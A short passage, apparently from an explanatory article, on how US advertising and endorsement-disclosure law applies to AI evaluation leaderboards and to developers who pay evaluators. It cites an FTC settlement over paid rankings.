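Advertising law has less effect on the evaluators themselves. A leaderboard is closer to a published review than to an advertisement, unless the evaluator sells places on it. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission for $350,000 over allegations that it had sold higher rankings while calling them objective. The commission also expects advertisers to disclose that they paid someone to endorse their products if readers would not expect the payment and would care about it. A developer that buys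 launch support and then uses the evaluator's chart in its announcement may therefore have to mention the fee. The duty is less clear when the developer paid only for private tests and quotes a public ranking that it got for free.
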